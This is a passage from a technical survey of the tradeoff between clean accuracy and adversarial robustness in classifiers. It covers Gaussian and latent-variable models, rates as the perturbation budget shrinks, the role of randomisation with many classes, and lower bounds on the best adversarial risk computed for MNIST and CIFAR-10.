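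Under an ℓ2 adversary, a tradeoff appears if the noise is stronger in some directions than in others. Let μ_i be the class mean in coordinate i and λ_i the variance of the noise. For equal classes, both optimal classifiers are linear, with weights

μ_i/λ_i for the lowest standard risk,

μ_i/(λ_i + τ) for the lowest adversarial risk,

where τ is zero without an attack and increases with the budget. The Bayes classifier puts a large weight on a coordinate with little noise, even if its mean is small. An adversary can exploit that weight, and τ limits it.

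For example, let one coordinate have mean ±2 and variance 1, and a second have mean ±0.3 and variance 0.01. With ε = 0.5, the Bayes classifier weights the second coordinate 15 times as heavily as the first, and has a clean error of 0.016% and an adversarial risk of 71%. The most robust classifier relies mainly on the first coordinate, and has a clean error of 1.4% and an adversarial risk of 5.5%. This tradeoff is much more severe than the one under ℓ∞ because ε exceeds the second coordinate's mean of 0.3, so the adversary can reverse the sign of that mean. Like the weak coordinates in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, the second coordinate is accurate only when no adversary perturbs it.

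*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* uses this model to study whether a single trained transformer can find the most robust classifier for each of many tasks. Each task is a randomly rotated copy of the same pair of Gaussian classes. The transformer receives N unmodified labelled examples from a new task and must classify another input that an adversary has shifted. Its parameters stay fixed, so it must infer the rotation from the examples.

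The paper proves that adversarial training on T tasks brings the adversarial risk on a new task to within order 1/√T + 1/N of the lowest possible value, provided the transformer has enough layers. One layer for each distinct noise level among the directions that carry information about the label is enough. Ordinary training also reaches the minimum if there is only one such level, but with two or more, its adversarial risk stays a fixed amount above the minimum even with unlimited tasks and examples.

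The excess clean error after adversarial training, mentioned in the first section, comes from the data distribution, because the trained transformer approaches the most robust possible classifier. The result connects this tradeoff to what training produces, which a proof about ideal classifiers cannot do alone. It assumes that all tasks share the same mean and covariance up to rotation, which the paper lists as a limitation.

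### Data with few underlying dimensions

Real images vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels suggests. Javanmard and Mehrabi (2021), in *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, cite estimates of about 14 underlying dimensions for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, and about 35 for CIFAR-10. They study two-class models in which a short latent vector z determines the input. In the simplest case, z is Gaussian with mean μ or −μ and unit variance, and the input is Wz, where W is a d × k matrix with d much larger than k.

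The smallest singular value of W, written σ, is the least factor by which W stretches any latent vector. The Bayes classifier recovers z from the input, and an ℓ2 shift of length ε moves the recovered vector by at most ε/σ. With equal classes, its adversarial risk is therefore at most

Φ(−‖μ‖₂ + ε/σ),

while its standard risk is Φ(−‖μ‖₂). For ‖μ‖₂ = 2 and ε = 1, the standard risk is 2.3%. The limit on the adversarial risk is 15.9% at σ = 1, 2.9% at σ = 10 and 2.3% at σ = 100. As σ grows, the adversary becomes powerless, and the Bayes classifier comes arbitrarily close to minimising both risks. Javanmard and Mehrabi prove this for unequal classes too, and for models where the label depends on z through a probability curve.

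In the previous section, Fawzi and colleagues also started from a Gaussian latent vector but reached the opposite conclusion. They assumed an upper limit on how much the generator stretches latent distances, so a small change to the image can be a large latent step. Javanmard and Mehrabi assume a lower limit that grows with the number of pixels. Their result requires σ to be large compared with the budget, as well as few latent dimensions. σ can be that large if every latent coordinate affects many pixels, since the small effects add up to a large ℓ2 distance. But an ℓ∞ budget of ε allows an ℓ2 shift of up to ε√d, which also grows with the number of pixels, so how fast σ must grow depends on the norm as well as the budget.

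Javanmard and Mehrabi show that an accurate classifier can lack robustness even on low-dimensional data, by constructing one whose standard and adversarial risks stay a fixed distance apart however large d becomes. They also prove that adversarial training can find a model that does well on both risks without being given the latent structure. To test the theory on more image-like data, they fitted a low-dimensional Gaussian model to MNIST and generated digits from it, which allowed them to compute the Bayes classifier exactly. The gap between the Bayes classifier's standard and adversarial risks vanished as the ratio of pixels to latent dimensions grew. The experiment used only generated digits, and real handwriting may include details that the fitted model leaves out.

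### Applying the models to real data

The striped intervals in the first section and the weak coordinates here show that more data and computing power will not always produce a classifier that is best on both risks. Accuracy and robustness do not always conflict, however, as some cases with equal Gaussian classes show. We cannot determine from these models which case a real dataset resembles, and small changes to a model can have large effects. Equal Gaussian classes can have no tradeoff, a negligible one or a severe one, depending on the noise and the norm.

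*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* tests for its mechanism in real data by training linear classifiers to distinguish handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave some weight to pixels only weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold. Ordinary training on the well-correlated pixels alone also produced a robust classifier, and adding the weaker pixels made it more accurate but less robust. This is good evidence that the model's tradeoff applies to linear classifiers. Nakkiran's rounding example is a reason not to extend that conclusion to all classifiers, because a linear classifier in that example also gains accuracy and loses robustness as it uses more coordinates.

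The two papers also disagree about what human vision implies. Nakkiran takes it as evidence that robust classifiers exist for images, and so rejects the view that the data make a tradeoff unavoidable. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* anticipates this argument, noting that people are less accurate than machines on some benchmarks, possibly because machines use brittle features that people ignore. Both could be right if people are robust but make a few more errors than the best machine. A robust classifier would then exist, but the last few points of accuracy might still depend on features that an adversary can reverse. Settling the question for a particular dataset would require estimating the lowest adversarial risk that any classifier could reach on it.

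## How the cost shrinks as perturbations get smaller

Each model in the previous section assumes a particular distribution. Other theorems cover broad families of distributions and describe how fast the robustness-accuracy tradeoff shrinks as the perturbation budget ε approaches zero. Nearly all concern two classes, here labelled 0 and 1.

### Boundary error as a perimeter

Let A be the region where a classifier gives label 1. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, define a perimeter for A that depends on the data:

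Per_ε(A) = (1/ε) · [P(Y = 0 and X is outside A but less than ε from it) + P(Y = 1 and X is in A but less than ε from its outside)].

The two probabilities add up to the boundary error, so

R_ε = R + ε·Per_ε(A),

R + R_ε = 2R + ε·Per_ε(A).

For a single classifier, this only restates the earlier split into standard risk and boundary error. Dividing by ε is useful because Per_ε(A) converges to a fixed number as ε shrinks, provided the boundary is smooth and the density of each class is continuous. That number is the length or surface area of the boundary, weighted by the density of inputs along it. The boundary error is then roughly proportional to ε. It is about half the boundary mass, because it counts only inputs with label 0 on one side of the boundary and only inputs with label 1 on the other.

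For the two equal Gaussian classes with means +1 and −1 and a decision boundary at zero, the weighted perimeter is 0.242. The standard and adversarial risks add up to 34.3% at ε = 0.1 and 32.0% at ε = 0.01, close to the minimum of 2R* = 31.7%.

The identity also limits how much clean accuracy robustness can cost. Let f₀ be a Bayes classifier and f_ε a classifier with the lowest adversarial risk. Since f_ε has no higher adversarial risk than f₀,

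R(f_ε) + boundary error of f_ε ≤ R* + boundary error of f₀,

so R(f_ε) exceeds R* by at most the boundary error of f₀. This argument works for any number of classes.

In the earlier example of three unequal classes on a line, the Bayes classifier has a boundary error of 11% at ε = 0.1, and the most robust classifier gives up 2% in clean accuracy. At ε = 0.01, both figures are ten times smaller, at 1.1% and 0.2%. The tradeoff remains, since giving up that 0.2% lowers the adversarial risk from 1.1% to 0.4%.

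A penalty on perimeter favours simple boundaries. Bungert and colleagues prove that under an ℓ2 adversary, some classifier with the lowest adversarial risk has a boundary without corners, even if the Bayes classifier's boundary has them. When there are several Bayes classifiers, the penalty can also determine which one adversarial training approaches. Bungert and Stinson show in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* (2022) that, under certain conditions, adversarial training converges to one with the smallest weighted perimeter as ε approaches zero.

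### How far the most robust boundary moves

Morris and colleagues measure the cost of robustness as a distance between regions. Let A₀ be the Bayes classifier's region for label 1, and A_ε a region with the lowest adversarial risk. Their Hausdorff distance is the farthest that any point of one region lies from the other. Within any bounded part of the input space, this distance is

- at most a constant times √ε if the boundary of A₀ may have corners but no infinitely sharp spikes,
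- at most a constant times ε if the boundary is smooth, with limited curvature.

The powers of ε do not depend on the dimension d, although the constants depend on d, the distribution and the norm. Morris and Murray earlier obtained a rate of ε^(1/(d + 2)) in *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2024). With d = 98 and ε = 10⁻⁶, ε^(1/(d + 2)) is about 0.87, while √ε is 0.001.

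The theorem assumes that inputs can occur everywhere and that each class has a continuous density. It also assumes that the more common label's lead over the other grows at least in proportion to the distance from the Bayes boundary. These assumptions make the two labels equally likely at the boundary, so the theorem does not cover data in which the input always determines the label, such as the three intervals.

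#### The proof

The proof removes a ball from A_ε and shows that this would lower the adversarial risk if A_ε reached too far beyond A₀.

1. Suppose A_ε contains a point at distance D outside A₀. Choose a ball of radius r near it that stays outside A₀, and give label 0 to the ball and a margin of ε around it.
2. Inputs with label 0 inside the ball are now safe from attack. Inputs with label 1 may become vulnerable within a slightly larger ball, of radius r + 2ε.
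3. The larger ball has (1 + 2ε/r)^d times the volume, or about 1 + 2dε/r times. But label 0 is more common here, by an amount proportional to D. The removal therefore lowers the adversarial risk if D is more than some multiple of ε/r.
4. Near a corner, the ball has to shrink with D to stay outside A₀, so r is about D/2 and the largest possible D is of order √ε. Next to a smooth boundary, a ball of fixed size fits, so the largest possible D is of order ε.

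A heuristic calculation suggests that √ε is the best possible rate for corners. Cutting off the tip of a right-angled corner to a depth r shortens the boundary in proportion to r, which reduces the boundary error in proportion to εr. The cut also mislabels an area proportional to r², where the two class densities differ by an amount proportional to r, so the clean error rises in proportion to r³. These effects balance when r is of order √ε.

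#### Distance is not clean error

Morris and colleagues use "accuracy" to mean this geometric distance, which can be much larger than the loss in clean accuracy. In the corner example, the boundary moves by about √ε and the clean error rises by about ε^(3/2). Ignoring constants, these are 0.1 and 0.001 respectively at ε = 0.01. A smooth boundary moves by about ε. This mislabels a strip of that width where the two class densities differ by about ε, so the clean error rises by about ε².

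The unequal Gaussian classes from the first section, with means ±1 and 20% of the data in the class at +1, show the same pattern:

| Budget ε | Distance the cut moves | Clean accuracy given up | Adversarial risk saved | Lowest adversarial risk minus Bayes risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 2.5 points | 2.2 points | 7.4 points |
| 0.1 | 0.077 | 0.044 points | 0.044 points | 1.6 points |
| 0.01 | 0.0070 | 0.0004 points | 0.0004 points | 0.15 points |

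Every row has a tradeoff, but it shrinks much faster than the perturbation budget ε, whereas the last column shrinks only in proportion to ε. At small budgets, almost all the harm the adversary does is therefore unavoidable, whichever classifier is used.

#### Finite data

Morris and colleagues also prove that both rates hold with high probability for classifiers fitted to n random examples, if n is large enough. For smooth boundaries in d dimensions, their condition requires slightly more than ε^(−2d) examples, apart from constants and logarithms. With ε = 0.1, this is about 10,000 examples in two dimensions and about 10⁷⁰ in 35 dimensions, the estimate for CIFAR-10 cited in the previous section. The theorem therefore gives no practical guarantee for image classifiers.

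### Erasing a region or paying for its boundary

Zhang, Peng and Yang ask what a learning method can guarantee with n examples on the worst distribution in a broad family. They measure the excess of the adversarial risk over the Bayes risk, R_ε − R*, under an ℓ2 adversary. Two numbers describe the family:

- The smoothness β limits how abruptly the probability of a label can change. With β = 1, its slope is limited. With β = 0.5, the probability may change by as much as √t over a short distance t. Values above 1 also limit how abruptly the slope changes.
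- The margin exponent α limits how many inputs are ambiguous. The share of inputs where the label probability is within t of 50% is at most a constant times t^α, so a larger α means fewer ambiguous inputs.

Inputs fill a d-dimensional cube with a density that is neither very high nor very low anywhere.

In a narrow region of width h where the more likely label differs from that of its surroundings, smoothness limits how far the label probability can fall below 50% to about h^β. A classifier can give the region the surrounding label, which adds about h × h^β = h^(β+1) to the clean error, or keep the region's own label, which adds about ε to the boundary mass. By the earlier two-sided comparison, both raise the adversarial risk, so the region adds about min{h^(β+1), ε} to that risk either way.

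The cost is hardest to avoid when the options are equally expensive, at h = ε^(1/(β+1)). The margin condition limits the number of such regions. All their inputs are within about h^β of 50%, so together they hold at most about h^(αβ) of the data, which allows h^(αβ−1) regions. Multiplying by ε gives the total:

ε × h^(αβ−1) = ε^(β(1+α)/(β+1)).

If α = 0.5, β = 1, ε = 0.01 and all constants equal 1, there are about three regions, each 0.1 wide, and the total is 0.01^0.75, or about 3.2%. If the total were proportional to ε, it would be 1%.

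This calculation applies when αβ < 1. For smoother label probabilities or fewer ambiguous inputs, the cost falls in proportion to ε, because a single boundary already costs about ε and narrow regions add little. In the borderline case, αβ = 1 with β > 1, regions of many different widths each contribute about ε, which adds a logarithm. With α = 0.5 and at least two dimensions, the rates are:

| Smoothness β | Cost of the attack, up to a constant | Reduction when ε falls from 0.01 to 0.0001 |
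|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | ε^(1/2) | 10-fold |
| 1 | ε^(3/4) | 32-fold |
| 2 | ε·ln(e/ε) | 55-fold |
| 3 | ε | 100-fold |

If the smoothness differs between coordinates, the least smooth one sets this rate, since the adversary can attack in that direction.

#### The effect of limited data

Learning from n examples adds a term that does not depend on ε. With one coordinate, α = 0.5 and β = 1, the lowest excess that any method can guarantee is of order

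n^(−1/2) + ε^(3/4).

The two terms are equal at ε = n^(−2/3), which is 0.01 for 1,000 examples. Below this budget, the shortage of data matters more than the attack. More data shrinks only the first term. Zhang, Peng and Yang prove that for some distribution in the family, every classifier has an excess of at least order ε^(3/4), even if its designer knows the distribution exactly. This establishes a gap between R_ε* and R*, but does not by itself establish a tradeoff.

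### The best adversarial risk for a given clean error

To find a tradeoff, Zhang, Peng and Yang limit the excess clean error, R − R*, to an allowance b on every distribution in the family. They then ask for the lowest adversarial excess that a method can still guarantee. Their Theorem 5.1 covers β ≤ 1 and αβ < 1. Apart from the term for limited data, the answer is of order

- ε^(αβ) if b ≤ ε^(β(1+α)),
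- ε × b^(−(1−αβ)/(β(1+α))) for b between ε^(β(1+α)) and ε^(β(1+α)/(β+1)),
- ε^(β(1+α)/(β+1)) for any larger b.

A small allowance forces the classifier to retain narrow regions and pay for all their boundaries. A larger one lets it erase them. For α = 0.5, β = 1 and ε = 0.01, with all constants again set to 1:

| Allowance b for excess clean error | Width of the regions in the hardest case | Number of regions | Adversarial excess |
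|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 0.01 | 10 | 10% |
| 1 point | 0.046 | 4.6 | 4.6% |
| 3.2 points | 0.1 | 3.2 | 3.2% |

An allowance below 0.1 points makes little further difference, because regions narrower than ε lie so close together that their vulnerable strips overlap. An allowance above 3.2 points doesn't help either, because erasing wider regions adds more risk than keeping them.

For each allowance and budget, the proof of the lower bound constructs a single distribution on which every classifier within the allowance has an adversarial excess of at least this order. When ε is small enough and b is well below the upper threshold, some less accurate classifier on the same distribution has a much lower adversarial risk. No classifier can then minimise both risks, so this is a tradeoff in the strict sense, and more data cannot remove it.

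#### When both optimal rates are out of reach

In the one-coordinate example, a method with the best possible rate for clean error has an allowance of order n^(−1/2). Zhang, Peng and Yang prove that such a method cannot also have the best adversarial rate if ε shrinks more slowly than n^(−2/3). For ε = n^(−1/2), the method's adversarial excess is of order n^(−1/3), while the best possible is n^(−3/8).

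The ratio between the two is n^(1/24). It is only about 1.8 for a million examples and reaches 10 at n = 10²⁴. The gap widens for larger budgets. With a million examples and ε = 0.01, the allowance is about 0.1 points, and the table above gives 10% compared with 3.2%.

#### Simulations and a medical dataset

Zhang, Peng and Yang test the tradeoff on simulated data with 3,000 examples and one input between 0 and 1. The more likely label changes at ¼ and reverses briefly around ½ and ¾, in two regions about 0.1 wide. Direct calculation shows that ignoring the first reversal adds 1.6 percentage points to a classifier's clean error, and ignoring the second adds 3.2. From a collection of fitted classifiers, they select the one with the lowest adversarial excess for each allowance between 2% and 10%. As the allowance grows, the adversarial excess stays nearly flat, then falls, then levels off,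 as the theorem predicts. Because the distribution contains the kind of regions that the theorem relies on, the experiment confirms the mechanism but doesn't show how common it is.

A simulation with 400 examples compares choosing the classifier's smoothing strength by clean error with choosing it by adversarial error. Using adversarial error greatly reduces the boundary mass at larger perturbation budgets, while clean error rises only modestly.

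They also apply their method, ALPHA, to 569 breast tumours described by three measurements. It adapts to the unknown smoothness by using held-out examples to choose how much to smooth. Averaged over 17 attack budgets from 0 to 0.08, its test error is 6.4%, compared with 6.8% for standard adversarial training of a neural network, 7.0% for TRADES, and 8.9% and 9.6% for two nearest-neighbour methods. The standard errors are about 0.2 points, so the advantage over the neural networks is small. The comparison does not show whether the tumour data has a tradeoff, because it does not estimate the lowest possible value of either risk.

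### Why a vanishing cost is compatible with a tradeoff

Morris and colleagues fix a distribution and let ε shrink, while Zhang, Peng and Yang look for the worst distribution at each ε. For example, the hard distribution for ε = 0.01 has three regions 0.1 wide. If ε drops to 0.0001 on that distribution, erasing a region still adds about 0.01 to the cost, but retaining it adds only about 0.0001. The best classifier therefore retains all three, and the cost falls in proportion to ε as ε shrinks further. The hard distribution for ε = 0.0001 instead has ten regions 0.01 wide.

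The assumptions also differ. Morris and colleagues assume that the more common label's lead in probability grows in proportion to the distance from the boundary, which corresponds roughly to α = 1 and β = 1. The worst-case cost is then proportional to ε, and Theorem 5.1 does not apply because it requires αβ < 1.

For a real dataset with a fixed perturbation budget, the size of the tradeoff depends on whether the data contain many regions narrow enough to be worth erasing. Neither theorem is enough to determine this, because the rates omit constants that depend on the unknown distribution.

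### Where three or more regions meet

The worst-case lower bounds of Zhang, Peng and Yang also hold for any larger family of distributions that includes their two-class ones. Their matching upper bounds and the rates of Morris and colleagues have been proved only for two classes.

One difficulty is that where three regions meet at a point, at least two have a corner there, so the smooth case does not apply. The ball argument also needs changing, because a ball removed from one region could join either of the other two, and neither label is necessarily better throughout the ball. Morris and colleagues hope that their √ε result for corners will help with such junctions, but they do not prove a multiclass version.

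Another difficulty is that the best response to an attack may be random. With two classes, randomness does not help, since Bungert and colleagues show that applying a suitable threshold to an optimal probabilistic classifier gives an equally robust deterministic one. This fails with three classes. *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification* (2022) analyses three inputs with different labels, where the adversary can move any two, but not all three, to a common point.

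For example, suppose three equally common inputs, each from a different class, lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of 1.9ε. An attacker can move any two of them to the same point, so a deterministic classifier can protect only one input, and its adversarial risk is at least 66.7%. A randomized classifier that chooses between the two possible labels with equal probability wherever a pair overlaps has an adversarial risk of 50%. Pairing examples that are within 2ε of each other also gives a lower bound of 50%, which is exact for randomized classifiers but too low for deterministic ones.

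*An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds* (2024) treats probabilistic classifiers as typically unavoidable in multiclass adversarial problems. A multiclass theorem about A_ε would therefore have to cover cases where the most robust classifier does not divide the input space into regions.

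## Best possible error computed for image datasets

If we treat each image in a finite dataset, such as the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, as equally likely, we know the resulting distribution completely. We can then use the distances between the images to compute the lowest adversarial risk any classifier can achieve, or at least a narrow range for it.

### Conflicts between examples

The adversary can change each example into any input within a ball of radius ε around it. A classifier is robustly correct on an example if it gives the correct label everywhere in the ball. Two examples with different labels conflict if their balls overlap, because a classifier cannot give both labels to an input in the overlap. For the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, the balls overlap exactly when the examples are at most 2ε apart.

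The conflict graph has a point for every example and a line between every two examples in conflict. A deterministic classifier, which always gives the same input the same label, can be robustly correct on every example in a set exactly when no two of them conflict. It can do this by giving every input in a ball the label of the example at the centre, because balls with different labels do not overlap when there are no conflicts. The lowest adversarial risk of a deterministic classifier is therefore the smallest share of the data whose removal leaves no conflicts.

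With two classes, this share is easy to compute. By König's theorem, the smallest number of examples whose removal leaves no conflicts equals the largest number of conflicting pairs that have no example in common, and fast algorithms find both. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal pointed out this connection in 2019, when they computed the lowest adversarial risk for two classes. With three or more classes, the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every large dataset.

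### A linear programme for randomised classifiers

A randomised classifier gives each label a probability at every input and draws its answer accordingly. The adversary knows the probabilities but has to choose the shift before the draw. Let p_v be the share of the data at example v, and let q_v be the lowest probability that the classifier gives to v's true label anywhere in v's ball. The adversarial risk is then

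R_ε = 1 − Σ_v p_v q_v.

Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, extend the conflict graph to a hypergraph, in which a "hyperedge" can join any number of examples. A group of examples forms a hyperedge if their labels are all different and their balls share a common point. The label probabilities at that point cannot add up to more than 1, so

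Σ_{v in e} q_v ≤ 1 for every hyperedge e.

A single example also counts as a hyperedge, which gives q_v ≤ 1.

These constraints are also sufficient, because a classifier can be built from any non-negative numbers q_v that satisfy them. At each input x, the classifier gives each label a probability equal to the largest q_v among the examples of that class whose balls contain x. The examples that supply these values form a hyperedge, because x lies in all their balls, so the probabilities add up to at most 1. Any label can receive the remainder. The lowest adversarial risk is therefore 1 minus the largest value of Σ p_v q_v under the constraints. Finding that value is a linear programme, which standard software can solve, and the solution also provides the best classifier.

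The adversary's side of the problem is the dual programme. The adversary gives each hyperedge a weight z_e ≥ 0, so that the weights of the hyperedges containing v add up to p_v. Whenever v occurs, the adversary picks one of its hyperedges in proportion to these weights and moves v to that hyperedge's common point. There, the classifier faces equally likely examples with different labels, and can be right about only one of them. Its accuracy is at most Σ z_e, so its risk is at least

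1 − Σ_e z_e = Σ_e (|e| − 1) z_e,

where |e| is the number of examples in the group. Merging two examples causes one error, and merging three causes two. By the duality theorem for linear programmes, the best attack and the best classifier give the same value.

Any attack therefore gives a lower bound, and if some classifier attains it, the attack and the classifier are both optimal. The earlier pairing argument for three unequal classes on a line, which gave a minimum of 4% for ε = 0.1, describes such an attack, so the minimum also holds for randomised classifiers. For t between 0 and 0.2, one pairing matches the B input at 1 + t with the A input at 1 − (0.2 − t)/6, and the B input at 2 − t with the C input at 2 + (0.2 − t)/3. The divisors are 6 and 3 because A is six times as dense as B, and C is three times as dense as B.

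### What randomisation gains

The smallest case in which randomisation helps is the equilateral triangle from the previous section, with three equally common examples from three classes. Under the ℓ2 norm, each pair of balls intersects when the sides are at most 2ε long, but all three share a point only when the sides are at most √3ε, or about 1.73ε.

With sides of 1.9ε, as before, only pairs of balls meet, and the constraints are

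q_1 + q_2 ≤ 1, q_1 + q_3 ≤ 1, q_2 + q_3 ≤ 1.

Adding them up gives q_1 + q_2 + q_3 ≤ 3/2, which confirms the earlier minimum of 1/2 for randomised classifiers. The matching attack gives each pair a weight of 1/6. A deterministic classifier can set only one q to 1, so its risk is 2/3.

If the triangle is small enough for the balls to share a point, the constraint becomes q_1 + q_2 + q_3 ≤ 1. The lowest risk is then 2/3 for both kinds of classifier. The common point makes no difference if one example has at least half the weight, because always predicting its label is then optimal in either case. (For these two configurations, Dai and colleagues print formulas for the best accuracy but label them as losses. With equal weights and a common point, their formula gives 1/3, and the loss is 2/3.)

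The same effect occurs with clusters of data. Dai and colleagues drew 1,000 points from each of three Gaussian classes in the plane, with means at distance 3 from the origin. If the means are evenly spaced, the balls around them with radius ε, the adversarial budget, meet in pairs once ε reaches about 2.6, and all three share a point once ε reaches 3. With a variance of 0.05, a deterministic classifier with a Y-shaped boundary matched the lowest possible risk up to ε ≈ 2.5. Beyond that, neither it nor a constant classifier was optimal.

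Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, study how much randomisation can help when there are more than two classes. If five equally common examples, each from a different class, form a ring in which each conflicts only with its two neighbours, a deterministic classifier can protect only two of them, so its risk is 60%. A randomised classifier can reduce the risk to 50%.

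The gain can be much larger with many classes. Suppose each of K classes has one example, at distance 1 from the origin on its own axis. Every two examples are √2 apart, so with an ℓ2 budget of 1/√2 every pair is in conflict, but no three balls share a point. A deterministic classifier can protect only one example, so with ten classes its risk is 90%, while a randomised classifier can achieve a risk of 50%.

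The gain from randomising cannot exceed 50 percentage points. If only the constraints for pairs applied, a standard result for such programmes guarantees an optimal solution with every q equal to 0, ½ or 1. The examples with q = 1 do not conflict, so a deterministic classifier can protect all of them, and it loses at most ½ on each of the others. Constraints for larger groups can only reduce what a randomised classifier achieves, and they do not restrict deterministic classifiers any further, so the limit still holds.

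The gain from randomisation also depends on the norm. Under ℓ∞ the balls are cubes with parallel sides, which all share a point if every two of them overlap, so the triangle example cannot occur. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that randomisation then helps only if the graph contains an odd ring of at least five examples with no other conflicts among them, or the same pattern with conflicts and non-conflicts exchanged. They also construct datasets for which the gain approaches 50 points under ℓ∞.

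### The optimal transport version

The adversary's problem also makes sense for continuous distributions. Let μ_i be the density of class i, scaled so that its total is the frequency of the class. The adversary turns each μ_i into a new density ν_i by moving every input at most ε. The best response to the moved data is its Bayes classifier, whose accuracy is the integral of the largest ν_i at each point. This gives

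lowest adversarial risk = 1 − min ∫ max_i ν_i(x) dx.

The lowest adversarial risk equals the highest Bayes risk that the adversary can create by moving the data. The earlier calculation for three equal Gaussian classes used this idea by shifting the classes towards each other.

With two classes, the adversary tries to make the classes overlap as much as possible. This is an ordinary optimal transport problem in which matching two inputs from different classes has cost 0 if they are within 2ε of each other and cost 1 otherwise. With more classes, an attack can merge inputs from several classes at once, so the problem becomes "multimarginal" optimal transport. García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim proved this equivalence for many classes, and Dai and colleagues independently found the version for finite data.

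### Making the computation feasible

Ten classes of 5,000 images each give about 10³⁷ possible groups with at most one image from each class. Both lines of work therefore let the adversary merge at most L examples at a time. This weakens the adversary, so the result is still a valid lower bound.

*An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds* limits how much truncation can lower the bound. If the best unrestricted attack gives a total weight of w_k to groups of size k, the reduction is at most

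Σ_{k > L} (k/L − 1) w_k.

For the small triangle with a common point, w_3 is 1/3. With L = 2, the formula allows a reduction of 1/6, and the bound falls by exactly that much, from 2/3 to 1/2.

The adversary can sometimes cause more errors by merging points into smaller groups, even when larger ones are available. The paper gives an example with six equally common points, three forming an inner triangle and three lying outside its corners. At a moderate budget, the best attack merges the three inner points and causes errors on two of the six points. At a slightly larger budget, it is better to pair each inner point with an outer one, which causes three errors.

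To check a truncated bound, Dai and colleagues also compute an upper bound by constructing a deterministic classifier. They put the examples in a random order, weighted towards those with a large q, and protect each example that comes before all the examples it conflicts with. No two protected examples conflict. If the upper and lower bounds nearly agree, the lowest risk lies in the narrow range between them.

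Much of the computation goes into finding hyperedges. Under ℓ2, a group forms a hyperedge if all its examples fit in a ball of radius ε, which the program can determine from their pairwise distances. For the CIFAR-10 training set at ε = 4, the bound from pairs took about three minutes to compute and the bound from groups of up to three took nearly three hours. The computation for groups of up to four did not finish within a day. Solving the 45 two-class problems separately and combining the results is feasible at larger ε, but gives a much weaker bound. *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds* offers a faster approximation, the Sinkhorn algorithm, whose values were somewhat lower than those of the linear programme.

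The method extends to other losses. Dai and colleagues note that the constraints on q stay the same for any loss that decreases as the probability of the true label increases. Suppose three examples with weights of 60%, 20% and 20% can all reach a common point. Under 0/1 loss, always predicting the first label is optimal and has a risk of 40%. Under cross-entropy, that classifier has an infinite loss because it gives the other two labels a probability of zero, so the best q values are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, with an average loss of 0.95. García Trillos and García Trillos show that, for a finite dataset, the calculation is a finite convex optimisation problem, and that truncation still gives valid lower bounds.

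### A bound on the sum of the two risks

The linear programme above minimises only the adversarial risk. It can also find the lowest possible value of R + R_ε if we enter each example twice, once with a ball of radius ε and once with a ball of radius zero. The second entry represents the unmodified input, which no adversary moves. Let c_v be the probability that the classifier gives to the true label of the unmodified example. Then

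R + R_ε = 2 − Σ_v p_v (q_v + c_v).

For examples with different labels, there are now three kinds of conflict:

- two shifted examples, if they are at most 2ε apart,
- one shifted and one unmodified example, if they are at most ε apart,
- two unmodified examples, if the inputs are identical.

The earlier classifier construction works for balls of any size, so the programme gives the exact minimum of R + R_ε over randomised classifiers. Any matching of conflicting entries that uses no entry beyond its weight gives a lower bound on this minimum.

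In the example with three unequal classes, the pairs of shifted inputs contribute 4% to the lower bound. The unmodified B inputs within 0.1 of another class make up another 2% of the data, and each conflicts with shifted A or C inputs at most 0.1 away. A and C are dense enough that each of these B inputs can be paired with a different shifted input. The sum of the risks is therefore at least 6% for every classifier, compared with the bound of 4% from nearby pairs in the earlier table. The cuts at 1.1 and 1.9 reach this 6% bound, with a standard risk of 2% and an adversarial risk of 4%.

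This calculation also tests for a tradeoff on a finite dataset. One classifier can minimise both risks if and only if the lowest sum equals R* + R_ε*. In the unequal example, the lowest sum is 6% but R* + R_ε* is 0% + 4% = 4%, so there is a tradeoff. With equal classes, both values are 13.3%, so there is no tradeoff. Varying the relative weights of each example's two entries would trace the whole curve of best compromises.

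### Results for MNIST and CIFAR-10

Dai and colleagues computed the lowest adversarial risk under ℓ2 attacks for a three-class version of MNIST with the digits 1, 4 and 7:

| ℓ2 budget | All training images | 1,000 training images per class | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45% | 0.20% | 0.25% |
| 2.5 | 2.60% | 1.93% | 1.49% |
| 3 | 10.98% | 8.77% | 7.73% |
| 3.5 | 25.87% | 22.83% | 21.81% |
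| 4 | not computed | 40.83% | 39.87% |

The lowest risk reported for all ten classes is zero at budgets of 1.52 and 2.0 on MNIST, and at 1.0 and 2.0 on CIFAR-10. The MNIST value at 2.0 must be rounded, because the three digits in the table, almost a third of the dataset, alone contribute about 0.14%.

These values are so low because images from different classes are far apart. The average distance from an image to the nearest image of another class ranges from 4.3 (for the digit 1) to 7.1 (for the digit 0) on MNIST, and from 8.2 (for deer) to 10.9 (for trucks) on CIFAR-10. At the average distance for deer, a conflict requires an ℓ2 budget of about 4.1, which is 29 times the 36/255 mentioned in the first section. Some images are much closer than average, so conflicts begin at smaller budgets. The most conflict occurs between birds and deer on CIFAR-10 at ε = 4, and between 4 and 9 and between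 7 and 9 on MNIST at ε = 3.

The ℓ2 result for CIFAR-10 also applies to the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Changes within that budget have an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74, so an ℓ2 adversary with a budget of 2.0 can make all of them. If the lowest risk is zero for the ℓ2 adversary, it is therefore also zero for the ℓ∞ adversary. Yang and colleagues measured ℓ∞ distances directly and found that the classes in several image datasets are more than twice the usual budgets apart. On the CIFAR-10 training images, some classifier therefore makes no errors with or without the adversary, so there is no tradeoff at these budgets.

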